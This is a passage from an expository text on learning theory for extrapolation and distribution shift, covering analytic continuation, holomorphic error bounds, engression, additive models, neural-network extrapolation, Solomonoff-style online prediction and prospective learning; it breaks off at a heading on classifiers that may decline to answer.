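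Analytic functions are much more rigid. Near every point, an analytic function equals the sum of its Taylor series, which depends only on the function's derivatives at that point. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are all analytic. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval have the same derivatives inside it, so they have the same Taylor series and agree as far as the series converges. Repeating the argument from a point near the edge of this larger interval extends the agreement further, for as long as both functions remain analytic. This process is called analytic continuation. If a learner knows that the true curve is analytic, the curve's values throughout the training range leave only one possibility beyond it.

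### What happens to a small error

Real data contain errors, and analytic continuation can magnify them enormously. The Chebyshev polynomials show how. The polynomial of degree n stays between −1 and 1 throughout the training range, but at a point x > 1 its value is

(ζⁿ + ζ⁻ⁿ)/2, where ζ = x + √(x² − 1)

At x = 1.25, ζ is exactly 2, so the polynomial of degree 10 reaches about 512. At x = 2, ζ is about 3.73 and the same polynomial reaches 262,087. If the learner's curve differs from the true one by 0.001 times a Chebyshev polynomial, the error grows as follows:

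| Degree | Largest error in the training range | Error at 1.25 | Error at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 262 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 524 | 137 million |

Since the degree can be as high as one likes, an error of 0.001 inside the range puts no limit on the error outside it. A learner can exclude the wildest errors if it also knows that the true function is bounded. The useful version of this assumption involves complex numbers. A function is holomorphic in a region of the complex plane if it has a complex derivative at every point there, which is equivalent to being analytic there. Suppose that the true function is holomorphic, with absolute value at most 1, inside an ellipse around the training range that crosses the real line at

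(ρ + 1/ρ)/2

for some ρ above 1. A polynomial of degree n can then approximate it with an error of roughly ρ⁻ⁿ inside the range and (ζ/ρ)ⁿ at x. Errors of size η in the data contribute up to about ηζⁿ at x. A higher degree reduces the approximation error but magnifies the data errors, and the best compromise leaves a total error of roughly

η^(1 − ln ζ / ln ρ)

With ρ = 4, the ellipse crosses the real line at 2.125. At x = 1.25 the exponent is 1/2, so data accurate to a millionth allow a prediction accurate to about a thousandth. At x = 2 the exponent is only 0.05, and the same data leave an error of about 0.5. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, call this "a weak form of stability". They also find that once there are enough samples, adding more does not change the size of the error. *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing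 kernel Hilbert spaces* (2019) conjectures that power laws like this one hold for analytic continuation in general.

Other knowledge about the region outside the training range can help. In *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, Hay and Sharon (2026) use "anchors", functions known to lie within some distance δ of the truth in that region. A rough physical simulation would qualify if its accuracy were guaranteed, but such guarantees are hard to obtain. If the learner's function is further than δ from the anchor, they replace it with the nearest function within δ. They prove that this never increases the error in that region and leaves it at most 2δ. For example, if the anchor is accurate to 1, a fit with an average error of 262 there ends up with an error of at most 2.

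### A guarantee for functions of many inputs

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study how far a learner can extrapolate a function with many or even infinitely many inputs. In their setting, D is uniform over the box in which every input runs from −1 to 1, and D' can be any distribution on a larger box in which the i-th input runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ.

They assume that the function is holomorphic in each input, but more so in some inputs than in others. One can think of this as a budget. Extending the ellipse for input i by one unit beyond the training range costs bᵢ, and the function must be holomorphic, with absolute value at most 1, for every combination of ellipses whose total cost is at most B:

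Σ bᵢ · ((ρᵢ + 1/ρᵢ)/2 − 1) ≤ B

A small bᵢ therefore means that the function is very smooth in input i. The condition that links smoothness to extrapolation uses a number p between 0 and 1, which determines how fast the error falls. With ζ defined as before, let rᵢ = ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1). The condition requires that

Σ bᵢ · (rᵢ − 1) < B

and that the products bᵢrᵢ shrink quickly enough for the sum of their p-th powers to be finite. (Strictly, this must hold for the smallest non-increasing sequence that is never below them.) Then, with high probability, a suitable polynomial fitted to m training examples has an error of at most

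C · (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

everywhere in the larger box, plus a term for noise. The constant C depends on the prices, the budget, the box and p.

Suppose that the box extends to 1.25 in every input and that p = 1/2. Then ζ = 2 and 2/p − 1 = 3, so every rᵢ is 8 and the condition becomes 7 · Σbᵢ < B. The exponent 1 − 1/p is −1, so the error falls in proportion to 1/m, apart from the logarithm. Faster rates and larger boxes both require smoother functions:

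| p | Error falls roughly as | Limit on Σbᵢ for a box to 1.25 | Limit on Σbᵢ for a box to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/√m | B/3 | B/13 |
| 1/2 | 1/m | B/7 | B/51 |
| 1/3 | 1/m² | B/31 | B/723 |

These requirements are demanding. If Σbᵢ is below B/7, the learner could put the whole budget into any single input and extend its ellipse by more than 7 units. So the theorem guarantees an error proportional to 1/m out to 1.25 only if the function remains holomorphic beyond 8 in every input. The logarithm is also large at realistic sample sizes. With a million examples, log⁴ m is about 36,000, so m/log⁴ m is only about 27. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the error falls as m becomes very large than about its size for a realistic sample.

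The learner needs to know the box, but not the prices or the budget. The polynomial fit in the theorem is impractical to compute because it requires solving a separate least-squares problem for each of a huge number of sets of polynomial terms. Adcock and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for neural networks that are specially constructed to imitate the polynomials.

### Why only the support of D' matters

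The bound covers the largest error anywhere in the box, and no distribution on the box can have an average error above that. The bound therefore holds even if D' puts all its weight outside the training range, where the weight ratio is zero and reweighting is useless.

To prove it, Adcock and colleagues compare pairs of polynomials from the class. For each pair, they divide the maximum difference in the larger box by the root-mean-square difference under D, and they call the largest possible ratio Δ. Some polynomial g in the class approximates the true function well throughout the larger box. The learned polynomial's error there is at most g's error plus Δ times the root-mean-square difference between the learned polynomial and g under D. They choose k polynomial terms that do not grow too fast outside the training range, which keeps Δ below √k. Both g's error and the root-mean-square difference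 shrink faster than √k grows, so the total error goes to zero.

Most bounds for distribution shift instead add a penalty for the distance between D and D', as the domain adaptation bound does. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn D into D'. If D is uniform over a cube that runs from 0 to 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and D' is uniform over one that runs from 0 to 1.25, this distance is about 1.4 (as a root mean square). More training data can reduce the error on D to zero, but the penalty stays the same.

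Additive bounds are weaker because they assume less. They typically require only a limit on how fast the function changes, so outside the training range it can rise or fall by any amount within that limit. The improvement comes from assuming the function is holomorphic, not from a better way of measuring shift.

### A "blessing of high dimensionality"

With one input, the error inside the training range falls exponentially as the degree of the polynomial rises. Stable extrapolation loses this exponential rate because it limits the degree. When extrapolating to 1.25, each added degree doubles the magnification of errors, so a learner that allows at most about 32-fold magnification has to stop at degree 5 (2⁵ = 32). If the learner keeps the magnification at √k, its error falls only as a power of k.

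With infinitely many inputs, the error falls only as a power of m even inside the training range. Adcock and colleagues show that, under their condition, extrapolating to a box of constant size preserves that power. They call this a blessing of high dimensionality, but the name is generous, because there was no exponential rate to lose. The result also depends on the function being smoother in the later inputs than in the earlier ones.

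If the function is smooth enough, the box can even widen without limit from one input to the next. Suppose bᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i³ and the i-th input extends to √i, so that the hundredth input can reach ten times its training range. If the bᵢ are small enough overall, the error falls almost as fast as m^(−0.75), compared with almost m^(−2) inside the training range.

If every label is accurate to within χ and p = 1/2, the theorem's best error bound is proportional to χ^(2/3), so reducing the noise a thousandfold reduces the bound only a hundredfold. Adcock and colleagues relate this to a result by the numerical analyst Lloyd Trefethen that analytic continuation in one dimension has an infinite condition number. The error can go to zero as the noise does, but the ratio of error to noise grows without limit.

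### From aircraft wings to turbulent fluids

Adcock and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on a standard formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, which has ten inputs. For nine of them, the formula is holomorphic up to a limit that ranges from 2.1 to 9 times the training range. The tenth has no limit, so they used 10 times. Each test box extended the same fraction of the way to the limit in every input. Even at a tenth of the way, fewer than 4% of test inputs fall within the training range, and the Wasserstein distance between D and D' is about 0.9. The networks had 15 layers of 150 units and learned from 10 to 1,280 examples. For every box tested, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, and the squared error was far below the Wasserstein distance.

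Two other formulas show how much extrapolation slows learning:

| Formula | Inputs | Error falls as, on D | Larger box extends to | Error falls as, on the larger box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuit | 6 | m^(−0.40) | 1.3 | m^(−0.19) |
| Piston | 7 | m^(−0.44) | 1.4 | m^(−0.21) |

For the circuit, halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples on D and about 38 times as many on the larger box.

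The fluid experiment used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The network received the initial pattern of swirling in a fluid and had to predict how it would develop over 50 time steps on a 64 × 64 grid. It was trained on between 150 and 4,800 simulations with relatively smooth initial patterns, then tested on 200 with rougher ones. Each pattern can be written as a sum of waves, with the strength of each wave treated as an input. Rougher patterns have stronger short waves, so those inputs go beyond their training range. The error again fell roughly as a power of the number of training simulations, and it fell more slowly for rougher patterns.

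These results illustrate the theorem but do not test it directly. The standard networks had no information about the test box, and the fluid simulations used normally distributed inputs, which the theorem does not cover. For a function of 32 inputs that is holomorphic up to 3, the theorem predicts convergence only for boxes that extend to less than about 1.34, but a practical polynomial method converged at 1.6 and 1.8.

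All the functions in these experiments come from physics or from formulas that are known to be smooth. Holomorphy excludes any function with a jump or a kink, including every yes-or-no labelling rule whose output changes at a boundary. Holomorphy can also fail just beyond the data. The density of liquid water follows a smooth curve between 10°C and 90°C, but continuing that curve to −10°C does not predict the density of ice.

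### When the noise comes before the curve

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, assume less about the curve and more about the noise. Statisticians usually assume that noise is added to the output, so that Y = g(X) + noise. Shen and Meinshausen study the case where it is added to the input instead:

Y = g(X + noise)

For example, the farmer's spreader might deliver up to 10 kilograms more or less than the farmer records. Some fields recorded at 80 kilograms then received almost 90, so their harvests contain information about g(90). If the variation instead comes from weather that adds to or subtracts from the harvest, the records contain no such information.

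Recovering g requires the whole distribution of harvests at each recorded amount. Assume that more fertilizer always means a larger harvest, and that the spreader's error has a median of zero and doesn't depend on the recorded amount. The median harvest at each recorded amount x is then g(x). Suppose the 90th percentile of harvests at 60 kilograms equals the median harvest at 65. The 90th percentile of the spreader's error is then 5 kilograms, so the 90th percentile of harvests at 80 kilograms is g(85). Higher percentiles extend the curve towards g(90).

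Shen and Meinshausen prove in general that this identifies g up to the largest recorded input plus the largest possible noise, so larger noise allows further extrapolation. Their method, engression, trains a network to turn an input and a random number into a simulated label. Training minimizes the average distance between simulated and real labels, minus half the average distance between two simulated labels for the same input. With enough data, the simulated labels follow the same distribution as the real ones. Methods that fit only the mean or a single percentile cannot identify g beyond the data, even if g is known to be increasing, because an increasing function can rise by any amount there.

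This assumption has consequences that a learner can check on D, unlike most assumptions about unseen inputs. If the noise is added after the curve is applied, harvests vary equally at every recorded amount, whereas if it is added before, they vary more where the curve is steep. The two models are equivalent only when g is a straight line.

Engression can still give a sensible answer when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the true relationship is Y = X + X² + noise and the training data contain only X = 1 and X = 2. Infinitely many quadratic curves fit the two averages, and their predictions elsewhere can be arbitrarily far off. Engression fits approximately the straight line 4X − 2, which predicts 14 at X = 4, where the true average is 20.

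Shen and Meinshausen also tried engression on air-quality data, predicting one pollutant from another after training only on the lowest quarter of the input's values. They used networks with 3 to 9 layers and trained each ten times. Outside the training range, ordinary regression's predictions varied wildly from one network to another, while engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted moderately.

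### Adding up separate effects

A function can also extend to unseen inputs when each feature contributes separately. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives the example of predicting lightning on the US East Coast from West Coast data. Both coasts have similar ranges of temperature and rainfall, but on the West Coast the rain comes in the cold season.

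Suppose that lightning risk is the sum of a temperature effect and a rainfall effect, and that the training data include cold wet days, warm dry days and a few cold dry days, but no warm wet ones. The missing risk is then

warm wet = cold wet + warm dry − cold dry

Without the cold dry days, the risk on warm wet days could not be predicted. Raising the effect of cold by any amount and lowering the effect of rain by the same amount would leave the predicted risk unchanged on cold wet days and warm dry days, but change it on warm wet days.

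For two features with any number of values, Dong and Ma prove that extrapolation works if D includes every feature value that occurs in D' and the training combinations do not split into groups that share no values. With ten temperatures and ten levels of rainfall, as few as 19 combinations can determine all 100. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes exactly which combinations are predictable for any number of features. In the lightning example, the warm, wet combination is predictable because the weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1 and cancel every feature except warm and wet.

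Predictions are unreliable when only a few examples link the groups. If cold dry days are 1% of the training data, the error on them can be ten times the overall root-mean-square error, and all of that error carries over to predictions for warm wet days.

Dong and Ma prove similar results for continuous features with a joint normal distribution, provided that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others and each feature has the same distribution in D and D'. For example, suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 in D and −0.9 in D'. If the true function and the learned one are both sums of separate effects, the mean squared error in D' is at most 19 times that in D, however curved those effects are. This bound depends on the effects not interacting. If lightning needs warmth and rain together, the sum can be badly wrong on warm wet days, and the training data contain no such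 days to reveal the error.

### How neural networks continue a curve

Without assumptions like these, neural networks face the same problem as other flexible methods. Dong and Ma prove that, under mild conditions, if D' has weight outside the support of D, two networks with two layers each can agree perfectly on D but differ greatly on D'. This can happen because a single ReLU unit can output 0 up to x = 1 and any multiple of x − 1 afterwards. If the training range ends at x = 1, adding this unit changes the network's output only beyond that range.

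A trained network's output far from its data depends largely on its design. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each of them. Any straight path eventually stays within one region, and from there the output changes linearly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that such networks therefore fail to extrapolate most nonlinear functions, but can learn linear ones if the training data are varied enough.

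For a classifier, this leads to unwarranted confidence. If the gap between the scores of two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 20 units, and the usual conversion into probabilities gives the leading class 99.995%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show that ReLU classifiers almost always behave like this far from their data. For images, where inputs have a limited range, they found that training the network to be unsure far from the data greatly reduces the problem.

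Networks built from tanh units instead level off to a constant beyond the training range, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). This is compatible with their success on the circuit and piston formulas, because those tests stayed fairly close to the training range. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) shows that networks which multiply the outputs of their layers together continue as polynomials of limited degree. A network does not always continue the way its individual units do. A GELU unit, a smoother relative of ReLU, grows on one side and flattens on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

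Researchers can use these tendencies by choosing inputs that leave the network a linear function to learn. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity. Networks given the masses and positions extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They did better when they also received each neighbouring object's mass multiplied by its displacement and divided by the cube of the distance, which is the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The extra input added no information about the objects, but it made the remaining function linear.

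## Predicting a sequence produced by a computer program

Most of the guarantees so far concern a learner that finishes training before the test inputs arrive. If somebody instead corrects every prediction for as long as the learner is in use, the learner needs no assumptions about smoothness, causes or the overlap between D and D', only a list of candidate rules that includes the right one.

With a finite list, the learner can predict whatever most of the unrefuted rules predict, as the spam filter with a thousand candidate rules did. This is called the halving method, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules. With N rules, the learner therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which rounds down to 19 for a million rules and 29 for a billion.

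*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) traces this bound to Nick Littlestone's work in the 1980s. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes Littlestone's model of learning as a game in which an adversary fixes a rule from the list and the learner then labels one input after another. The bound still holds if the adversary chooses the inputs with full knowledge of how the learner works, because the proof relies only on the number of rules and assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs.

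The earlier impossibility results depend on the learner receiving no corrections. With the interleaved points, a learner without test labels could get every test point wrong because it couldn't distinguish the "ones" world from the "zeros" world, whereas a learner that receives corrections makes at most one mistake. The same is true when the learner has to choose between the obvious spam rule and its contrary.

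### From a list to every program

The halving argument fails when the list of candidates is infinite. Suppose the candidates are all the thresholds on a line, each of which labels everything to its left 1 and everything else 0. An adversary can keep presenting points between the rightmost known 1 and the leftmost known 0, and tell the learner each time that its answer was wrong. Some threshold always fits the corrections, so the adversary can force mistakes forever. Yet the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn from random draws.

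The remedy is to give the candidates' votes unequal weights. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed taking every computer program as a candidate and giving a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k). If no program is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most 1. Suppose for now that every program eventually gives an answer. Each mistake by the weighted vote then eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight, so at most 2^(−m) is left after m mistakes. A correct program of k bits keeps its weight of 2^(−k), so m is at most k. If a 30-bit program can compute the threshold, the vote therefore makes at most 30 mistakes.

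Solomonoff's own predictor gives probabilities instead of votes. Let Wₙ be the total weight of the programs that fit the first n labels. The predictor gives the n-th correct label the probability

pₙ = Wₙ / Wₙ₋₁

Multiplying these probabilities together cancels everything except the first and last weights, so the product p₁p₂…pₙ equals Wₙ/W₀. This is at least 2^(−k), because W₀ is at most 1 and the right program is still included in Wₙ. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), it follows that

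Σ (1 − pₙ) ≤ ln(1/(p₁p₂…)) ≤ k ln 2

The left-hand side is the expected number of mistakes if the learner picks its answers at random with these probabilities. For a 100-bit program the limit is about 69, however long the sequence. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives this argument for any set of weights, with a limit of ln(1/w) for a rule of weight w. It adds that for most rules a number of errors proportional to k is unavoidable.

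### Inputs that nobody has to predict

Solomonoff originally studied the prediction of a single stream of symbols. Classification fits this setting if inputs and labels alternate in one stream, but then the bound depends on the length of the program that produces both. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is short, but a program that generates realistic films would be enormous.

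Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the total error on the labels alone can grow without limit, even when the right label is always 0. For some sequences of N inputs, it is at least proportional to log N/(log log N)². This happens because the predictor also gives programs more weight for predicting the inputs. A program that reproduces the inputs so far and then gives a wrong label can have a substantial weight just before it fails, and other programs can do the same later. The growth is very slow, and the sum of the squared errors stays finite if there is a limit on the rule's running time.

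The derivation above avoids the problem because it gives the programs the inputs and tests them only on the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the total error of this "online" version is at most k ln 2 plus a constant for every sequence of inputs. The inputs can come from D for a million steps and then from a D' that shares no inputs with D, or they can come from no distribution.

### A rule that flips at time T

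The labelling rule may change as well, provided that a program can describe the change. Suppose every message arrives with its number in the sequence, and the right rule swaps "spam" and "fine" from message T onwards. A program for this rule consists of the old program, a short instruction to swap the answers, and the number T. By a standard bound that Hutter uses, describing T takes at most about

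log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T

bits, which is 29 bits for T = 1,000,000. The flip therefore adds only about 20 to the limit on expected mistakes, apart from a small constant for the instruction.

But the learner doesn't predict the flip. The program that flips has about one 500-millionth of the weight of the one that doesn't, and a million correct answers don't change that ratio, because the two programs give the same answers until message T. At message T the learner is almost certain of the wrong label, and one correction then eliminates the program that doesn't flip.

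A flip at message 1,000,000 takes fewer bits to describe than one at message 1,483,902, so the learner assigns it a higher probability. Hutter's bound on the error at a single step n is also higher when n can be described in fewer bits. The learner's predictions are therefore least confident at round numbers, which is useful only if the world tends to change at round numbers.

The bound limits the expected number of mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Of two filters with the same limit of 69, one could make all its mistakes in the first week and the other could spread them over forty years. The bound also counts all mistakes equally, however much harm they do. If a mistake can cause a loss of up to c, we can conclude only that the expected total loss is at most c · k ln 2. If the office lets its filter release payments, and one particular fraudulent invoice would bankrupt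 the company, a limit of 69 expected mistakes doesn't protect the company, because paying that invoice could be one of them.

A wrong hypothesis can thus agree with the true one until an error matters most. It needs only one exception, such as "release any invoice above ten million", and no number of smaller invoices counts as evidence against it. If the true rule is the shorter of the two, its greater weight protects the company. But the true rule may be the one with the exception, as in the flip example, and then the preference for short programs favours the wrong rule.

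Another limitation is that the learner needs the right answer after each prediction. If all the training messages come from D and two programs disagree only on D', the learner still can't tell which program is right when it reaches D'. If the corrections stop at that point, it can make the same mistake forever. Hutter proves that, for any sequence a program produces, the predictor eventually gives a probability close to 1 to the entire remaining future. But this may happen only after the shift, so the learner may still need corrections on D'.

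### Limited computers and neural networks

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) adapts the argument to noisy labels, limited computers and neural networks. Here the learner's loss on each label is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label. The loss is almost zero for a confident correct answer, one bit for an even guess between two labels, and many bits for a confident mistake.

Bushnaq starts with programs of one fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and gives them all the same weight. Shorter programs still end up with more weight, without anyone adding a preference for simplicity, because there are more ways to write them. If a program needs only 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so it has 2^900 versions with a combined weight of 2^(−100).

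If a program of C bits gives the true probabilities of the labels, the learner's total expected loss exceeds that program's by at most C bits. Suppose each label has a one-in-four chance of being flipped. Even someone who knows the rule loses 0.81 bits per label on average, or about 8,113 bits over 10,000 labels. If C = 100, the learner's expected loss is at most about 8,213 bits. This bound again holds for any inputs.

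To make the learner computable, Bushnaq stops every program that exceeds a fixed amount of memory or running time. The true program may then be too slow to take part, but the bound holds against every program that stays within the limits:

learner's loss ≤ program's length + program's loss

So if an exact simulation of the weather would take centuries, the learner still does nearly as well as the best short program that finishes in time. Switching to a different type of computer increases the program's length by the length of a program that translates between the two. It also requires proportionally more memory and raises the running time from t to a multiple of t log t.

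The version for neural networks replaces programs with settings of the network's parameters (its adjustable weights). All settings within some range start out equally likely. Choose any setting w, and let V be the fraction of the range in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε of those at w, for every possible input. After N labels,

learner's loss ≤ log₂(1/V) + Nε + loss at w

The term log₂(1/V) replaces program length. If a network behaves as desired whenever 100 of its parameters lie within the right hundredth of their ranges, whatever the values of the others, this term is 664 bits. If 1,000 parameters have to be that precise, it is 6,644 bits. A larger tolerance ε increases V but adds more to the total with every label.

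This bound applies under distribution shift because V counts only settings that match w on every possible input. Singular learning theory, the existing theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks, measures a similar volume but requires a match only on average over D. In a revised version of *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq expects that theory's measure of complexity to stay the same or increase if the match must hold on all inputs, and asks how large the increase would be.

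The answer affects how much the learner can lose after a shift. Suppose the settings that match w on D fill 2^(−500) of the range, and those that match it everywhere fill 2^(−700). Even endless training on D would leave the second group with only 2^(−200) of the first group's weight. Ignoring the tolerance, the learner could still lose up to 200 bits more than w after the shift. These bounds apply to ideal Bayesian learning, which reweighs every possible setting after each label, not to the training methods people use in practice.

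Bushnaq leaves open whether a network learner of this kind can match the program learner. The conjecture is that for every program within the limits, the network's loss is at most the sum of the program's length, the program's loss, Nε, and a constant for describing the computer to the network. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary networks, because the definition of a network used here includes families of polynomials, which can't imitate a general-purpose computer.

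Some networks can imitate one, including transformers that write out intermediate steps, but the attempted proof falls short even for them. In the discussion of *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes trying to store each bit of a program in its own unit of the network. A short program leaves many units unused. The conjecture holds exactly only if the parameters of those units are free to take any value, but they are restricted because the units have to stay switched off. Bushnaq's attempts therefore ended with a bound in which each bit of program adds more than one bit of loss. A cleverer construction might avoid this, or the network may need some further property that nobody has identified.

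### Can any predictor be universally reliable?

Solomonoff's full predictor uses every program without limits on time or memory. No computer can run it, because some programs never give an answer and there is no general method for identifying them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown a deeper difficulty in 1963, when he criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

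*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of Putnam's argument that no computable predictor converges to the right answers on every sequence of zeros and ones that a program can produce. Suppose one did. A program could then calculate, at each step, the probabilities that the predictor gives to 0 and 1, and output a symbol with a probability of at most one half. The predictor would never give the correct symbol in this sequence a probability above one half, so it wouldn't converge, which contradicts the assumption.

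Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to get as close as possible by accepting approximations. If we run all the programs for longer and longer, more of them produce answers, and our estimates of the weights rise towards their true values. But a prediction is a ratio of two weights, so its estimate can move up or down, and a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. The estimates do converge, but we can never tell how close they are. Sterkenburg shows that allowing more powerful, uncomputable predictors doesn't help either, because a version of the diagonal argument applies at each higher level.

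Defenders reply that the predictor is an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff called it "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg objects that this ideal gives little guidance. We can present any computable method as an approximation of some version of it by choosing the right limits and the right universal machine (the computer on which we measure program length). And no computable approximation is reliable on all computable sequences, which is the property that made the ideal attractive.

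Which rule has the shortest program can also depend on the choice of machine. Switching machines changes the length of every program by at most a constant, and Hutter argues that this constant is of reasonable size for natural machines. But a machine with a built-in instruction to flip at message 1,000,000 would make the flipping rule the shorter one, much as grue was the simpler term in Goodman's invented language. For any particular sequence, two machines can assign probabilities that differ by any factor. A 50-bit translation between machines adds at most 35 expected mistakes to the bound, but the prediction at the first unfamiliar input may still depend entirely on the machine.

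According to Sterkenburg, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders of the method can't answer both the objection that it is uncomputable and the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of machine. They can use computable approximations to deal with uncomputability, but two approximations need not converge on the same predictions. Defenders who use them can therefore no longer appeal to long-run convergence to show that the choice of machine is harmless.

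Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's success. The proof of the bound works for any weights that give the right program a positive weight, so all such weights guarantee eventual success. Program length determines which rules the learner finds quickly. Hutter defends weighting by length on the grounds that no other computable choice of weights can improve the bound for any rule by more than a constant, though that constant depends on the choice.

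This approach still assumes that a program produces the sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption very weak, and Hutter notes that finding a physical system that is not computable would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, a basic principle of computer science. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate. We can avoid the assumption by asking only that the predictor do almost as well as every method in some pool. A weighted mixture of the methods achieves this on every sequence, because its total loss exceeds that of a method with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. But if the pool contains all computable predictors, the mixture isn't computable and so is not in the pool. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, and that we should instead study the assumptions behind each learning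 method.

This conclusion is right, but it barely weakens the results about shift. A vote among a million rules is computable, and so is Bushnaq's learner with its limits on time and memory. Putnam's construction doesn't refute the results about these learners, because the sequence that defeats such a learner comes from a program that has to run the whole learner, and that program isn't on the learner's list. These learners can't work in every computable world. The results assume that some rule on the learner's list is at least approximately right, both before and after the shift.

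### When the shift itself follows a pattern

A learner can't predict the first time a rule flips, but it can predict the next flip if the rule has flipped every 20 steps for a year. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) describes two tasks that alternate this way. No fixed rule does well on both. A learner that adapts after each switch needs new labels every time, but one that has noticed the alternation can keep a rule for each task and switch on schedule. The paper calls this prospective learning.

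In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) turn the idea into a theory. They replace D and D' with a single random process that generates all the data, past and future. After a training period, the learner receives no further corrections and must produce a sequence of predictors, one for every future time. It is scored on their average error over the long run.

Their simplest examples have no inputs, only labels of 0 or 1. The table gives the lowest error that a learner can expect when it knows the process:

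| How the labels behave | One fixed prediction | Predictions that vary with time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 20% at every step | 20% | 20% |
| 1 with probability 20% at odd steps and 80% at even steps | 50% | 20% |
| Each label differs from the last with probability 90% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, but each future step counts 10% less than the one before | 48% | 36% |

In the third row, the label changes at nearly every step, but the occasional exceptions accumulate, so the current label doesn't help predict the label many steps later. A shift can therefore follow a simple, perfectly known law and still be unpredictable in the long run.

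De Silva and colleagues prove that a version of ordinary error minimization approaches the best possible long-run error for a finite family of processes, under two conditions. The learner's sequences of rules must include some whose error is close to the best possible, and the sequences' past errors must become a reliable guide to their future errors. The assumption about the world is in the second condition, which fails if the alternation stops the day after training ends.

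In practice, their method gives a neural network the time as an extra input. Every future time lies outside the training range, so a network given the bare number would have to extrapolate. They instead represent the time with waves that have periods of 2, 4, 6 steps and so on, which keep returning to values already seen in training. This builds in the assumption that the future repeats the past in cycles.

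In one experiment, the task was to report whether a number was positive or negative, and the two labels swapped every 20 steps. The network with time as an input approached zero error, while guessing gives 50%. Other experiments rotated through four image-recognition tasks, switching every 10 steps. The network again approached the best possible error, and three methods without a time input did far worse. The theorem doesn't specify how to feed the time into the network, but on one image collection, attaching it to the image instead of to a later layer raised the error by almost 20 percentage points.

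### How hard it is to find the pattern

A universal predictor could discover such schedules by itself, since "swap every 20 steps" can be written as a very short program. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, far too many for any computer to try one at a time, even in the version with time limits.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove that a faster method exists if computers can efficiently approximate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Computers could do this if the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, were easy to solve on average.

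Suppose that a program of s bits, which may use random numbers, generates a sequence. Their algorithm predicts the probabilities of the next symbol to within ε in a fraction 1 − δ of the rounds, on average, once the number of rounds reaches a constant times

s / (ε²δ)

For a 1,000-bit program, with ε and δ both at 0.1, this is a million rounds times the constant. The algorithm divides the past into blocks, treats the completed blocks as background information, and extends only the current one. It works this way because the sequence as a whole can contain structure that takes too long to uncover. When that structure is divided among many blocks, the average amount per block is small enough to handle.

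The guarantee covers any program that runs in a limited time, including one with a hidden state that changes the distribution after every step. But the program of s bits now has to generate the inputs as well as the labels, so a complicated source of inputs makes learning slower. The algorithm also cannot control which rounds fall in the bad fraction δ, and they could all come just after a shift. Reducing δ makes the algorithm much slower, because its running time grows with the program's running time raised to the power 1/δ, which is the tenth power at δ = 0.1.

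The assumption about NP may well be false. Earlier work that Hirahara and Nanashima build on showed that efficient inference is possible on average exactly when there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on these functions. If they do exist, a short program with a secret key of a few hundred bits can produce labels that no efficient learner could predict noticeably better than by guessing. A weighted vote over all programs, by contrast, would make at most a few hundred mistakes on these labels before it found the key.

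## A classifier that may decline to answer

The learners in the previous section could cope with any shift because somebody corrected them after every prediction. Often nobody does, as when a mail filter at a new office sorts a month of mail before anyone checks its labels. The impossibility theorems for covariate shift then apply again, but only to learners that must label every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner decline to answer, and proves a guarantee for every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension without assuming anything about how D' relates to D.

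### What the learner has to achieve

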